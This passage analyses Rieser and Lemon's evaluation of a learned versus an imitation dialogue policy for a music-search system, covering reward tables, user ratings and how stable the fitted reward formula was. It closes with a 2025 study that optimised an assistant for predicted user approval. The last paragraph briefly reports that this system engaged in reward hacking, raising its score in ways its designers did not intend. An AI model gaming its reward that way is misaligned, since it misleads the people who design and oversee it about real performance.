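| Average per dialogue | Imitation, simulated | Learned, simulated | Imitation, real users | Learned, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
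| Turns | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Songs on screen | 61.4 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Songs spoken | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Reward | −1,741 | 44 | −628 | 38 |

The learned policy behaved much the same with real users as in simulation. The imitation policy did better with real users, who tended to give their most specific information first, while simulated users mostly answered what the system had asked. The simulation therefore overstated the learned policy's advantage in dialogue length, which was 2.5 turns in simulation but only 0.8 with real users.

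Rieser and Lemon describe the reward difference as 50 times more in simulation and almost 18 times more with real users. These multiples have no clear meaning because the imitation policy's average reward was negative. Most of the gap must come from the steep penalty for long lists.

The users' ratings are better evidence. They answered on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | Imitation | Learned |
|---|---|---|
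| Task Ease | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing of results | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Screen and speech together | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Spoken results | 4.94 | 5.55 |
| Would use in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |

All five differences were significant (p < .001). Each person tried both policies, so the gain couldn't have come from the learned policy having more generous raters, as it might have in Walker's test of ELVIS. Women clearly favoured the learned policy, while men's ratings differed less between the two. Performance on the secondary driving task didn't change.

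Rieser and Lemon also report that Task Ease was 49 per cent higher with the learned policy than in the original Wizard-of-Oz study, which had different users, another language, spoken input and a five-point scale. Compared with the imitation policy, the increase was 15 per cent.

### Fitting the formula again

A formula fitted to one set of dialogues may stop predicting ratings once a system has been optimised for it, because optimisation will steer the system towards situations in which the formula overestimates ratings. Rieser and Lemon tested for this by checking whether new data gave the same formula and how accurately the formulas predicted ratings. They outline the idea in *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation* (2008) and give the details in the 2011 article.

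They repeated the regression separately on the dialogues with each policy. The weights below are on the smaller scale:

| Fitted to | Completion | Multimodal score | Length | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-of-Oz study | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| Imitation policy | – | 0.54 | −0.34 | 0.55 |
| Learned policy | – | 0.49 | −0.36 | 0.48 |

Adjusted R-squared includes a small deduction for each measure in the formula. Completion dropped out of the later formulas because users completed almost every task, as it had from ELVIS's first formula.

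The last two rows are the most informative because the same people did similar tasks under the same conditions, and only the policy differed. The formulas in these rows are nearly identical, with an R-squared of 0.98 between them. Optimising the policy doesn't seem to have changed how users' ratings of ease related to length and presentation.

The original formula was less stable. The R-squared between it and the new formulas was only 0.22, although Rieser and Lemon call the reward "relatively stable" because the signs stayed the same. Length had more than twice the weight of the multimodal score in the Wizard-of-Oz study, but only about two-thirds of its weight in the user tests. This ratio affects what a learning algorithm learns, because it determines how many extra questions a better list is worth. The change also appears with the imitation policy, so optimisation can't be the cause.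 Typed input, real systems in place of human operators and a different scale could all have contributed.

For accuracy, Rieser and Lemon used the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical distance between a predicted and an actual rating. They used cross-validation when fitting and testing on the same data set. The last column here adds the error from always guessing the average, which equals the standard deviation of the ratings:

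| Fitted to | Tested on | Error (points) | Error as published percentage | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-of-Oz study | Wizard-of-Oz study | 0.82 | 16% | about 0.7 |
| Imitation policy | Imitation policy | 1.27 | 18% | 1.84 |
| Learned policy | Learned policy | 1.06 | 15% | 1.44 |
| Learned policy | Imitation policy | 1.23 | 18% | 1.84 |
| Imitation policy | Learned policy | 1.03 | 15% | 1.44 |

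Rieser and Lemon conclude from the similar percentages that the Wizard-of-Oz formula predicts about as well as the others despite its poor fit. But the percentages divide the error by the top of the rating scale, so they are low whenever ratings vary little. The formulas from the user tests predict better than guessing and carry over from one policy to the other, but the Wizard-of-Oz formula apparently does no better than guessing. The figure of 0.7 is based on a standard deviation of 0.14, which the 2008 paper gives for rescaled ratings, so it may not be exactly comparable. Even so, an R-squared of 0.144 allows only a small improvement on guessing.

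The table also omits the most relevant test, which would apply the Wizard-of-Oz formula that supplied the reward to ratings from the user tests. The published averages allow a rough substitute. If the weights are standardised and users' own multimodal ratings go into the formula, it predicts that the learned policy will raise Task Ease by about 0.09 standard deviations. The actual increase was about 0.44. The reward used in training, which had the curves in place of ratings, errs in the other direction. It rose by 666 points, or 6.7 on the smaller scale, which exceeds the full range of the seven-point scale if the units are rating points. Both versions correctly predict which policy users preferred but are far off on the size of the difference.

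The refitted formulas can't test the curves either, because they use the multimodal ratings directly. This may account for part of their better fit, since they predict one of a user's ratings partly from another. It remains unknown whether users liked lists of 15 songs best. The learned policy displayed nine songs on average and rarely showed many more than 15.

Graphs of predicted and actual ratings also show that the Wizard-of-Oz formula was least accurate for short dialogues. These were rare in the study, where most dialogues ran to more than 14 turns. The reward penalised every turn, and the learned policy averaged about five, fewer than in most of the study's dialogues even if the 14 turns include the users' turns. Optimisation had therefore led the system to produce the kind of dialogue for which the formula had the least data. Henderson and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem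 by keeping their policy close to the data.

Users liked the result anyway, probably because shorter dialogues and shorter lists really were improvements. Rieser and Lemon regarded the original formula as a first estimate and the refitted ones as more reliable. They proposed updating the reward with ratings from a deployed system but didn't train a second policy on the refitted formula to see whether it behaved differently.

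### From chosen measures to learned predictors

Rieser and Lemon still had to decide which measures the regression could use. During the 2010s, many designers kept using a bonus for success and a penalty for each turn, while others trained neural networks to predict success or satisfaction from the record of a dialogue. Developers of language-model assistants now commonly use reward models, which score the text of a conversation. They train these models on people's judgements of earlier replies, often made by paid raters rather than the assistant's users.

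In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta instead trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to receive a "love" reaction from users, and combined its output with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live comparison, the assistant optimised this way received 28 per cent more love reactions. Optimising for predicted approval therefore increased actual approval, at least as measured by the same kind of reaction.

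The researchers also encountered reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its designers didn't intend, and had to balance the approval reward against the other rewards.
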